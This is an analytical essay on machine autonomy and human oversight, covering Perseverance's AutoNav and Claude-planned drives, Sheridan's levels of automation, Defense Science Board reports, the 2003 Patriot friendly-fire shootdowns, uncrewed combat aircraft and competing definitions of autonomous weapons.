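The rover was free to choose its own way around obstacles for about three quarters of the distance. Yet the same engineers write that it did over 90 percent of its driving autonomously, and they do not explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that for part of the unguarded distance the rover was mapping the ground while it followed a path that people had drawn, and those metres would count as evaluated. Maimone and colleagues use the stricter meaning when they describe the record drive of 19 June 2025. They say the rover drove 403 of 411 metres autonomously, meaning in AVOID_ALL mode. By that standard the figure for the whole journey is 75 percent.

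Even the 75 percent figure measures the rover's permission to make decisions more than the decisions it made. On flat, empty ground, a rover in AVOID_ALL mode may drive straight towards its goal, just as it would in UNGUARDED mode, and every metre still counts towards the figure. It also counts a metre of smooth ground the same as a metre of jagged rock. The difference in terrain mattered a good deal early in the mission. When ENav had driven about half of the rover's first 2.2 kilometres, *MLNav* (2022), a paper on improving the software, described ENav as still far behind human drivers on complex terrain, where it often failed to find a path that existed. In many cases, people drove the rover through the difficult stretch themselves and then handed over to ENav for the rest.

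Wheel damage is a more mundane explanation for Curiosity's 6.2 percent. Early in that mission, small sharp rocks began to punch holes in the wheels, and the rover's software did not avoid such rocks. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* quotes an engineer, Trosper, as saying that Curiosity "couldn't AutoNav because of the wheel-wear issue". The operators therefore had good reason to do the driving themselves, and letting the software continue would have been over-trust. For Perseverance, engineers changed the wheels as well as the software, partly to make the wheels more durable, so better wheels may account for some of the rise from 6 percent to 90.

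### Who decides what in a day's driving

Scientists decide where a rover should go, but they have to negotiate. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on Curiosity, Perseverance or both, and described three levels of planning. A strategic plan sets milestones for the next two to three months. A second plan covers the next three to five sols, or Martian days. The exact plan usually covers one sol, and the team starts with the latest data on the rover's condition. Geologists and researchers looking for traces of ancient life want different observations, and engineers run simulations to tell them what the rover has the power and time to do.

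Once they have agreed, engineers called rover planners draw the route. They study the terrain in pictures from orbit and from the rover's cameras, and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. They also mark any areas it must avoid. Then they send the commands to Mars. "Under normal conditions," Chan and colleagues write, "execution only minimally deviates from the plan."

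Perseverance's drive on 12 September 2021 shows which decisions are left to the rover. It was approaching Séítah, an area of Jezero Crater. Verma explained in a mission blog that the team had used pictures from Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled with Perseverance, to confirm that the rover could cross the ground along the planned route. The rover drove 8 metres to build its first map of the terrain, then 167 metres with AutoNav. People had chosen the destination and the route, and the software worked out where to put the wheels.

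Afterwards the rover sends back pictures and data, and engineers check how far it got, how much the wheels slipped and whether anything went wrong. If the rover stopped because a measurement passed a limit, which is called a fault, people have to find the cause and plan the next move. The team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill has had up to 60 engineers. They don't always check one day's driving before the next begins. In its longest stretch without human review, Perseverance covered 699.9 metres over three days.

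The rover also has some discretion about science. A program called AEGIS examines wide-angle pictures on board and selects targets for closer study. McCarthy thought it would be impossible by 1970 to write a program that contained people's idea of what is interesting. AEGIS comes a little nearer to that, but people still decide what kind of rock it should look for.

### How engineers change the limits

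When Perseverance landed, its engineers had set ENav to reject any slope steeper than 16 degrees. They based the limit on how a test copy of Curiosity had performed in pure sand, the worst case. The limit hardly mattered on the crater floor. But for two months in the spring of 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav at all, and people had to plan every metre. The team then revised the settings, including the slope limit, after simulations indicated that this would not harm the rover's overall performance. Perseverance later became the first rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation.

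Raising a number in a settings file gives the rover more freedom without making it better at driving. If it could already climb those slopes safely, the old limit was a clear case of under-reliance, but its engineers did not know that in 2021. Bradshaw's diagram has an axis for how capable a machine is, while the people who set limits can only act on what they have tested. When the machine is expensive and they cannot repair it, its actual capability and its tested capability may differ greatly for years.

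A software update in August 2025 gave Perseverance new driving features, but the rover was not allowed to use them for months. Maimone and colleagues had the features ready but could not finish testing them, because engineers had removed some wheel motors from the full-size test copy of the rover to find out how long they would last. The team sent the software to Mars anyway and kept the new features switched off until it could complete the tests. That seems to be sensible caution and not a failure of trust.

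Sometimes people have to relax a rule because the software can't handle the terrain. Perseverance measures its progress by tracking features of the ground from one picture to the next. Late in 2024 it reached a stretch with almost no features to track, and two drives ended in faults. For the next attempt, the rover planners turned off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They reasoned that the ground was firm and that the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of spinning its wheels. It drove 26 metres before there were enough features in view for the software to work again. The rover had more freedom that day because its engineers knew facts about the ground and the wheels that its software did not use.

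ENav has a related weakness on loose ground. Its height map records shape, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), a proposal to add a trained model to the existing software, points out that shape alone doesn't reveal how far the wheels will slip or how much the soil will give. People make this mistake too. The team expected an easy climb up a hill called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before, but the soil was so loose that drive after drive ended in a fault. Rover planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and guessed correctly that it would be less slippery there. With some backwards and sideways driving, the rover reached the top.

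Some new abilities lead directly to more freedom. A rover that estimates its position from its own movements becomes less certain of it the farther it drives. According to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*, this uncertainty kept the team from extending the 699.9-metre record. In February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, Perseverance corrected its position without help by matching its pictures to a stored orbital map, as it had done while landing. Because the computer that does this has faulty memory, the software accepts an answer only when two runs agree. Engineers hope the rover can now drive for kilometres on a single plan, since they can let it go farther before checking where it is.

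### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes whose waypoints came from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. NASA called them the first AI-planned drives on another world. ENav had been planning short paths since 2021, but this was the first time AI had done the route planning normally done by rover planners on Earth.

Claude received high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It used these to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and to plot a continuous path with waypoints. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that JPL engineers first gave the model information they had collected over years of driving the rover. The model then built the route out of ten-metre segments, criticised and revised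 its own draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language made for Mars rovers.

The engineers ran the commands through their everyday simulation, which models more than 500,000 variables, to predict the rover's position along the route and look for hazards. They also reviewed the plan themselves and made minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, so the rover drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

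NASA's announcement says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same imagery and data as they do. Anthropic's account contradicts both points if "route" means the one sent to Mars. The correction was small, but people made it using evidence that only they had looked at. Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate Claude will halve their route-planning time. This is plausible, but the estimate was published by the company that sells the model and is based on two drives. Neither account compares Claude's route with one that a person drew for the same ground.

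The change of planner on those two days did not make the rover itself more autonomous. It received waypoints, as it always does, and found its own way between them. NASA's animation of the second drive shows the paths ENav was evaluating as lines spreading out in front of the wheels. If a human planner had drawn exactly the same route, Perseverance would have had the same abilities and freedom.

Someone could object that the machine should include both the rover and the software that plans for it. That larger machine did more of the work in December than in November, and people did less. Counting this way is reasonable, and it is useful for working out how many planners a mission needs. But the larger machine gained capability and hardly any freedom, since engineers had to check everything Claude wrote and decide whether to send it to Mars. It would have more freedom if a similar model ran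 on board and the rover followed its routes without waiting for approval. JPL managers have said they would like to put such systems in rovers.

### Whether full autonomy is a myth

David Mindell, an MIT professor who has worked on robotic submersibles for years, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves: Robotics and the Myths of Autonomy* (2015) that people pay too much attention to machines that work alone. According to The Space Review's review of the book, he thinks the best systems guide people and take over some of their workload while leaving them involved. Mars rovers are one of his main examples. Teams on Earth carefully plot the rovers' paths and tasks, so the rovers become extensions of those teams.

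Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Opportunity and its twin Spirit, remarked that a geologist on Mars could do in days what the rovers did in years. This slow pace does not trouble Mindell, who replied that nothing in geology requires a quick response because the rocks will still be there.

Bradshaw and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side. They call "autonomous system" a misnomer because no machine or person is competent in every task and situation. A thermostat, for example, works well by itself in ordinary conditions but not in Antarctica. They also argue that a more capable machine changes people's work rather than simply replacing them. Someone who used to do the task now has to set goals for the machine and monitor it, which takes a different kind of skill and sometimes just as many people.

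Two interruptions in human control support Mindell. In January 2025, a wildfire near Pasadena forced JPL to close, and the mission suspended operations for twelve days. About a year later, Mars passed behind the Sun, making it risky to send commands, and Perseverance did not move for a month, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars*. The rover could presumably have driven, but nobody had given it a destination, and the team preferred that it stay still while they could not reach it.

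The reply to Mindell is that decisions have still moved from people to machines. In 2023 Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. According to NASA, it drove 759 metres instead of the straight-line 520, largely because AutoNav steered it around rocks that were invisible from orbit. Planners could not have plotted those detours in advance. With an older rover, they would have had to move it a short distance, wait for pictures and plan again, and JPL estimated that the crossing would have taken about three times as long.

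Speed matters more than Mindell allowed. Perseverance completed the length of a marathon in June 2026, after five years and four months on Mars. Opportunity had needed eleven years and two months, according to JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). Although the rocks will still be there later, rovers wear out and budgets end, so a faster rover can reach more places before its mission is over.

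Mindell can accept all of this, because he objects to the idea of a machine that needs nobody, and a rover that finds its own way around boulders still needs somebody to want something on the other side. His description of rovers as extensions of their teams fits less well. An extension should carry out what the team has decided, but at Snowdrift Peak the team had made no decision about most of the rocks. His view is better supported by the choice of destination and the limits on risk, which people have kept control of even as the software has improved. They could have handed over more of both but have not yet seen a good reason to. He would find it much harder to explain a rover that kept exploring and picked its own targets during the next month Mars spends behind the Sun.

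## Levels of autonomy and human-machine teams in defence

NASA's engineers describe a rover's independence with percentages, but military engineers have more often used levels, which rank machines by how much they do before a person has to act. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people could control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank wanted a vocabulary for the ways an operator and a computer can divide a task, and they listed ten. The table paraphrases the simpler wording that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000.

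| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
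| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6, where doing nothing no longer prevents the action but allows it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, so the scale mixes who makes the decision with who is told about it.

A machine can also move between levels of autonomy. In Sheridan's laboratory at MIT, an operator could teach an experimental arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator moved the arm by hand to record its positions, then pressed a button to run the program. The arm gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If it met strong resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and started again. The operator could take over again at once by pulling the control stick. Within a few minutes, the same arm went from the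 bottom of the scale to near the middle and back.

Sheridan's later paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), written with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, dealt with a different weakness: the ten levels mainly describe decisions and actions, but a computer can also do much of the work that comes before a decision. They therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. They advised designers to consider first how automating each function would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the machine was and how serious its mistakes would be.

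### One air-defence system, four ratings

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what the four ratings add. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers can distinguish types of missile and calculate where they will land, and the crew see the results as icons on their screens. The system also sends coded signals to aircraft to check whether they are friendly, a process called "identification friend or foe", or IFF. Once launched, an interceptor tracks its target with its own radar and corrects its course.

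| Function | What Patriot does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Scans the sky, follows each object and sends the IFF query | High |
| Analysing it | Classifies each object and predicts where a missile will land | High |
| Deciding | Proposes a target and waits for approval, or fires unless the crew stop it | Level 5 or 6, depending on the mode |
| Acting | Guides the interceptor to the target | High |

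Averaging these ratings into a single number would hide the switch between approval and veto, which is the difference that matters most to a pilot overhead. Using only the third rating, which covers the decision to fire, would hide how much that decision depends on the computer's classification. A crew who must approve every shot appear to be in charge, but they base their approval on an icon the computer chose. If the classification is wrong, requiring the crew's approval (level 5) can be no better than giving them a veto (level 6).

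### The Defense Science Board's advice

By 2012 the US armed services had spent much time and money defining levels of autonomy and planning development around them. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, advised them to stop. The board defined autonomy as a capability that enables an action of a system "to be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing.'" Later in the report it said more simply that whatever people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous.

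The Defense Science Board objected to the services' use of Sheridan's scale as a ladder, on which a vehicle sits at one level for a whole mission and engineers work their way up. It did not object to the scale as a description of what a person and a computer are doing at a given moment. A drone on a real mission can be at several levels at once, since its software may be holding a course without help while its camera operator searches a road by hand. The board also thought the ladder made engineers concentrate on the computer and neglect how it works with its operator. They then built brittle machines, which do well in expected conditions but fail abruptly outside them, and the services had to add staff to cope.

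The board proposed replacing levels with the question of who does what, and when. Its framework covers the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander separately, and it allows the division of work to change between take-off, the main task and landing. It also lists trade-offs that a designer should address openly. For example, software that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer fits. The framework is more useful to a designer than a numbered level, but it doesn't give a buyer a quick way to compare two drones.

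The board complained that the services were making too little use of automatic take-off and landing, route planning, and software that brings an aircraft home when it loses its radio link. It blamed this partly on commanders' fear of computers taking "uncontrolled action". In response, it made its best-known statement, that no machine, soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is fully autonomous, and that people supervise all of them to some degree.

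The phrase "to some degree" makes this claim very hard to refute, because it covers both a crew watching every shot and a general who approved the rules a month earlier. The comparison with soldiers also helps defenders of machine autonomy more than the board may have intended. A soldier follows orders, serves under rules that others wrote and answers to a superior, yet few people would say that she has no autonomy. If she keeps some autonomy under supervision, then supervision alone can't deprive a machine of it. The sceptic has to point to another difference between them, such as the soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order.

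Four years later the Defense Science Board (2016) distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones, which its earlier definition had not done. It called a system automated, and not autonomous, if prescriptive rules govern it and permit no deviation. An autonomous system has to compose and select among courses of action by itself, using its knowledge of the world and the situation. The board repeated that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it preferred the term "autonomous capabilities". It also reported that the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and uncrewed vehicles were remotely operated. An interceptor that fires by a fixed rule is autonomous under the 2012 definition but only automated under the 2016 one. The board's advice to stop arguing about definitions therefore did not settle what the word meant.

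### Objections to levels, and a case for keeping them

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their article on the myths of autonomy in response to the 2012 study. They welcomed its advice and added objections of their own, several of which were new. They were not entirely independent of the study, since the board had drawn on earlier work by one of them, David Woods.

One problem with levels of autonomy is that they are not reliably in order. Engineers can't always say whether one action is "higher" than another, and a machine may be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. Sheridan's list has this problem near the top. At level 8 the machine informs the operator only when asked, while at level 9 a well-written program might report every important event, so the operator would be better informed at the supposedly higher level.

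Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent, so handing over a calculation looks much like handing over a judgement or coordination. Levels encourage people to think of activities as a sequence when many happen at once. They also give engineers little help in turning a division of labour into software. Most important for military use, a scale of how people and machines divide the work can't show how well they work together.

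Even so, a scale can be useful for some purposes. Drivers can use SAE's levels of driving automation to learn whether they must keep watching the road, even if the levels reveal little about how good the car is. Researchers now propose similar scales for AI agents. There is also some evidence that the degree of automation predicts how people will perform. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload. When the automation failed, however, people coped worse, particularly if it had been making decisions and not just analysing information. A designer who knows only that a system has moved from recommending to deciding therefore has some reason to expect that people will cope less well when it fails.

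That pattern may not hold outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, agree with David Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They write that this leads to "a frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. So a level is a reasonable first description of one function at one time, but a poor basis for deciding how many people a system needs or how safe it is.

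### How automating one task changes the others

The missing element is interdependence between people and machines, which exists when how well one does its part depends on what another does or communicates. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that engineers who automate a subtask redistribute the work rather than simply remove it from the operator's list, which creates new dependence between whoever does the subtask and everyone who relies on the result.

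Suppose a computer takes over a soldier's job of watching a radar screen and judging what each moving point is. The soldier no longer has to classify the points, but now has to know when the computer is likely to be wrong. That is a different skill and probably a harder one, because the soldier no longer gets the daily practice that would develop it. The commander also has to decide which classifications the crew may act on without calling headquarters.

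In 1983, long before drones were common, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* observed that automation was creating jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018), Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues reject the promise that automation needs fewer people and less training. They write that operators take on the extra work of monitoring and coordinating with the machine, and need training to a high standard. One of these writers, John Hawley, had studied Patriot crews for the Army.

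Bradshaw and colleagues compare what designers promise with what happens in practice, drawing on work that Woods and others published in 1997. Designers promise that a machine will free people's attention, but operators end up with more to keep track of. Designers also promise that operators will need less knowledge, but an operator who has been out of the loop may lack the context to make a decision when one is needed. Even a real gain in efficiency may not reduce anyone's workload, because organisations use any improvement to do more, and to do it faster. Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems. For example, an air force that halves the work of flying a drone may well give the same operator two.

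A machine can change people's work and still save more trouble than it causes, as a dishwasher does for most people who use one. The argument applies most strongly where the work is fast, conditions vary and people must act on a machine's output, as was the case for Patriot crews in Iraq.

### The friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a British Tornado GR4 returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, and both of its crew died. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reported that they killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, instantly. In a third incident, according to FlightGlobal, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system targeted his aircraft.

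The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements and called it unacceptable. The number of engagements was small. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets comes to 18 percent. The small number doesn't make the failure less serious, because coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the same skies, and even a rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

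Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the icon on the screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer, because the Tornado's equipment had apparently failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were under attack.

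The investigators found that the classification criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct voice or data link to their headquarters and could not check their screen against a wider picture. The ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Defence minister Ivor Caplin's report, as quoted by The Register, described "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" who lacked equipment that could have helped them.

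The crew still made the decision and could have held fire. They could see the icon, and they knew the IFF query had gone unanswered, but both pieces of information came through the machine, and both were misleading. With a minute to act and no one to ask, the crew had very little basis for disagreeing with the machine.

The loss of the F/A-18 involved a different kind of dependence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, reconstructs it in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, crews were keeping their launchers on standby. On 2 April a false track appeared that looked like a ballistic missile, and the commander ordered the launchers made ready, intending to prepare for a shot. But the system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired when the launchers became ready. The same order would have been harmless in the other mode. On Sheridan's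 scale the decision had moved from level 5 to level 6, and on this account the commander did not have that difference in mind.

The official inquiries differed more in what they stressed than in their accounts of what happened. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that looked at training. For twelve years, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. The argument from interdependence would predict this, because the Army had automated part of the crews' job and then trained them for a narrower version of it.

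The Defense Science Board (2005) produced a classified report on Patriot and published a summary. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also found that the identification systems performed poorly and that the battery could not combine its radar data with that from other sensors. The board called the poor identification "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It still considered Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles.

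"Too much autonomy" fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because the crew that fired on the Tornado made that decision themselves. The phrase fits the Tornado only if it refers to autonomy in analysis. Giving the crew a larger say would have helped if they had also had other information, more time or better training, but just adding another button to press would have changed nothing. The board's 2012 study gives friendly-fire deaths as an example of the new ways to fail that more autonomous equipment brings, and cites Hawley's work on Patriot as evidence.

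### What a pilot commands and what an uncrewed wingman decides

The US Air Force is now trying to build a closer partnership between pilots and uncrewed aircraft through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The jets will carry weapons or sensors and take orders from a pilot who is also flying their own aircraft. The first two prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew on 27 August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed on 31 October.

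The pilot is meant to give an uncrewed jet a task, such as holding a position in the formation or searching an area, and let its software work out the route, speed and manoeuvres. The rules on autonomous weapons govern whether the jet may choose what to attack. The division of work between pilot and software resembles that between rover planners and Perseverance, but the planners have most of a day to check a route, while a pilot may have seconds to notice that a jet has misinterpreted an order.

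Anduril said that nobody was remotely flying the YFQ-44A with a stick and throttle on its first flight. The aircraft followed a plan, controlled its own engine and flight surfaces, and came back to land when an operator pressed a button. This behaviour is autonomous in the board's 2012 sense. Whether it meets the 2016 definition depends on how much of the course of action the software had to compose for itself, and following a prepared plan on a test range may not have required much.

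Shortly before that flight, on 21 October 2025, General Atomics and its partners had the pilot of an F-22 fighter over Nevada use a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20, an older drone that stood in for the new aircraft. The test showed that the radio link and the commands worked. Finding out whether a pilot in combat has enough attention left to use them is much harder and would take more than one demonstration.

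The next step was to add software that carries out missions. In February 2026, General Atomics reported that the YFQ-42A had flown with a program made by Collins Aerospace while an operator on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours. Shield AI supplies a program for Anduril's aircraft. The Air Force has written a common standard so that it can replace the mission software without replacing the jet. The Defense Science Board had recommended this separation in 2012 because the services bought vehicles as hardware, although their autonomy was mostly software.

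The separation divides the designer's role between the company that built the aircraft and the company that wrote the mission software, with the Air Force setting the standard that connects them. This makes things harder for the people in the team, because a pilot who has learned how one program carries out an order to search a valley can't assume that the next one will do it the same way. Years of common training take care of much of this with a human wingman, but an update could change a software wingman's behaviour overnight, and somebody has to tell the pilot.

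### Experiments on mixed teams

The largest recent experiments measuring how well people and machines work together involve office work rather than military operations. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had 2,310 people make advertisements in a shared online workspace, each paired with either another person or an AI agent. People paired with an agent produced 60 percent more per worker and wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. The productivity figure counts only human workers, so a person and an agent could score higher than two people and still make fewer advertisements.

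In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI model. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on quality, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. On average, one person with the model did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person with the model made little difference to average quality, but pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas.

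These results don't show that combining a person with a machine beats using the better of the two. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended towards gains. Combining the two helped when the person had been better than the AI and hurt when the AI had been better.

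A likely explanation is that people had to judge when to trust the machine and were not very good at it. The Patriot crew had a minute to make the same judgement. The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023, and AI models have improved a great deal since. That probably makes the problem worse for decision tasks, because the machine alone now does better on more of them, and a person's corrections may lower the result. This is still not a good reason to remove the person from a weapon's controls, because experiments measure average performance and an air force also has to worry about rare, disastrous errors.

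McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, simulated a ground crew for a reconnaissance drone, with a pilot, a navigator and a photographer who communicated by text. In ten teams the pilot was a computer program, in ten an ordinary participant, and in ten an experimenter trained to coordinate well. Teams with the program did as well on the overall mission as teams of ordinary participants, but photographed targets less efficiently. Teams with the trained experimenter did best on most measures.

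The program could fly the aircraft, so a lack of flying skill doesn't explain the gap. Good coordination involved giving people the information they needed before they asked for it, which the experimenter did deliberately. With only ten teams in each group, the estimates are rough, but they support Bradshaw and colleagues' claim that ability at a task and ability to work with others are separate. A measure of how much the program did without help would not have shown the difference.

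### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Military researchers often call such machines teammates, but not everyone accepts the term. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people rely on in a team, so people may be unable to trust them as they trust one another. They recommended designing robots to complement people rather than imitate them. Evans, Robbins and Bryson object on moral grounds in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaboration suggests parties of similar standing, whereas an AI system is a product that a company has designed for its own purposes, and that calling it a colleague obscures the company's role.

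People who call a machine a teammate can answer that the word sets a standard for engineers. Bradshaw and colleagues say that any "team player", human or machine, must be able to observe, understand and predict what the others are doing. An engineer who follows this standard will build something better than a silent tool, and the machine doesn't need a self to meet it. Calling a machine a "tool" can also mislead. People don't expect a simple tool to warn them that it is about to fail, and a crew who thought of Patriot's display as that kind of tool might not look for the reasons behind an icon.

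But the standard was demanding for the machines of the time. In 2016, the Defense Science Board listed shared mental models, mutual predictability and an understanding of intent among the abilities of autonomous systems that "may be available long term". Language models have since made it much easier for a machine to discuss an order, though a fluent explanation may not accurately describe what the software will do.

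The critics have the better argument about responsibility, and Bradshaw and colleagues supply part of it themselves. They write that only people are held responsible for consequences and only people decide how much authority a machine gets. A human wingman who shoots down a friendly aircraft will face an inquiry and may lose their career. If an uncrewed jet does the same, engineers will update its software, and the inquiry will turn to its pilot, its designers and the officers who approved it. "Teammate" is therefore a reasonable name for what engineers are trying to build, but it is misleading about who must answer for what the machine does.

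## Autonomous weapons, human judgement and responsibility

A government has to define autonomous weapons before it can restrict them or decide who is responsible for what they do. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the British Ministry of Defence have defined them very differently.

### Three definitions and three weapons

The American definition is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. In the current version, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted when it took effect, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Human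 Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator". This changed little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

In 2021 the ICRC, which works to uphold the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. By its account, a person first activates or launches the weapon. The weapon's sensors then compare what they detect with a target profile, which is a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank, and a match triggers the attack. The person who activated the weapon doesn't choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where it will strike.

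In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, and again in 2017, the British Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would use this understanding and what it perceived to work out how to bring about the result its commander wanted. The 2011 note classed a system that follows rules, however complex, as only automated if it lacks a human level of understanding of the situation.

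The close-in defence guns that most navies have are a test case for these definitions. A gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx protects a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. The gun's radar searches the sky, and its computer uses an object's speed and course to classify whether it is a threat. In automatic mode the gun then fires without waiting for the crew, although they can stop it. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile, a distance such a missile covers in a few seconds.

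The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, is a small drone with a warhead. It circles over an area until it detects a transmitting radar, then dives into the radar. The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper, by contrast, watch video over a satellite link, choose a target themselves and fire.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | Older British definition |
|---|---|---|---|
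| Close-in ship gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Autonomous | Automated |
| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Arguably autonomous | Autonomous | Automated |
| Remotely piloted drone | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

The word "arguably" comes from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is sensible. If a crew launches a Harpy to search a valley for any radar, the weapon selects the target. But if they launch it at one battery they already know about, they can claim to have selected the target themselves, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

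Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to strike a particular formation of tanks that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected. The directive's examples of such groups, which include a particular flotilla and a particular flight of aircraft, don't settle how far a group can break up before someone has to select targets again.

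The word "can" is another difficulty, because a weapon may be able to attack by itself without being authorised to. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find, track and attack a target by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. Just Security therefore treats a weapon as autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select targets. Under this definition, which combines self-sufficiency with self-directedness, a commander could make the Altius autonomous by issuing a new standing order, without any change to the drone.

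### What the choice of definition does to regulation

All three definitions exclude the remotely piloted drone. The British one also excludes the other two weapons and nearly everything else that the Pentagon and the ICRC would count as autonomous. Probably no weapon met the British definition when the Ministry of Defence adopted it. Language models that can turn a plain-English order into a plan come closer than anything did in 2011, but it is open to dispute whether they understand the order in the ministry's sense.

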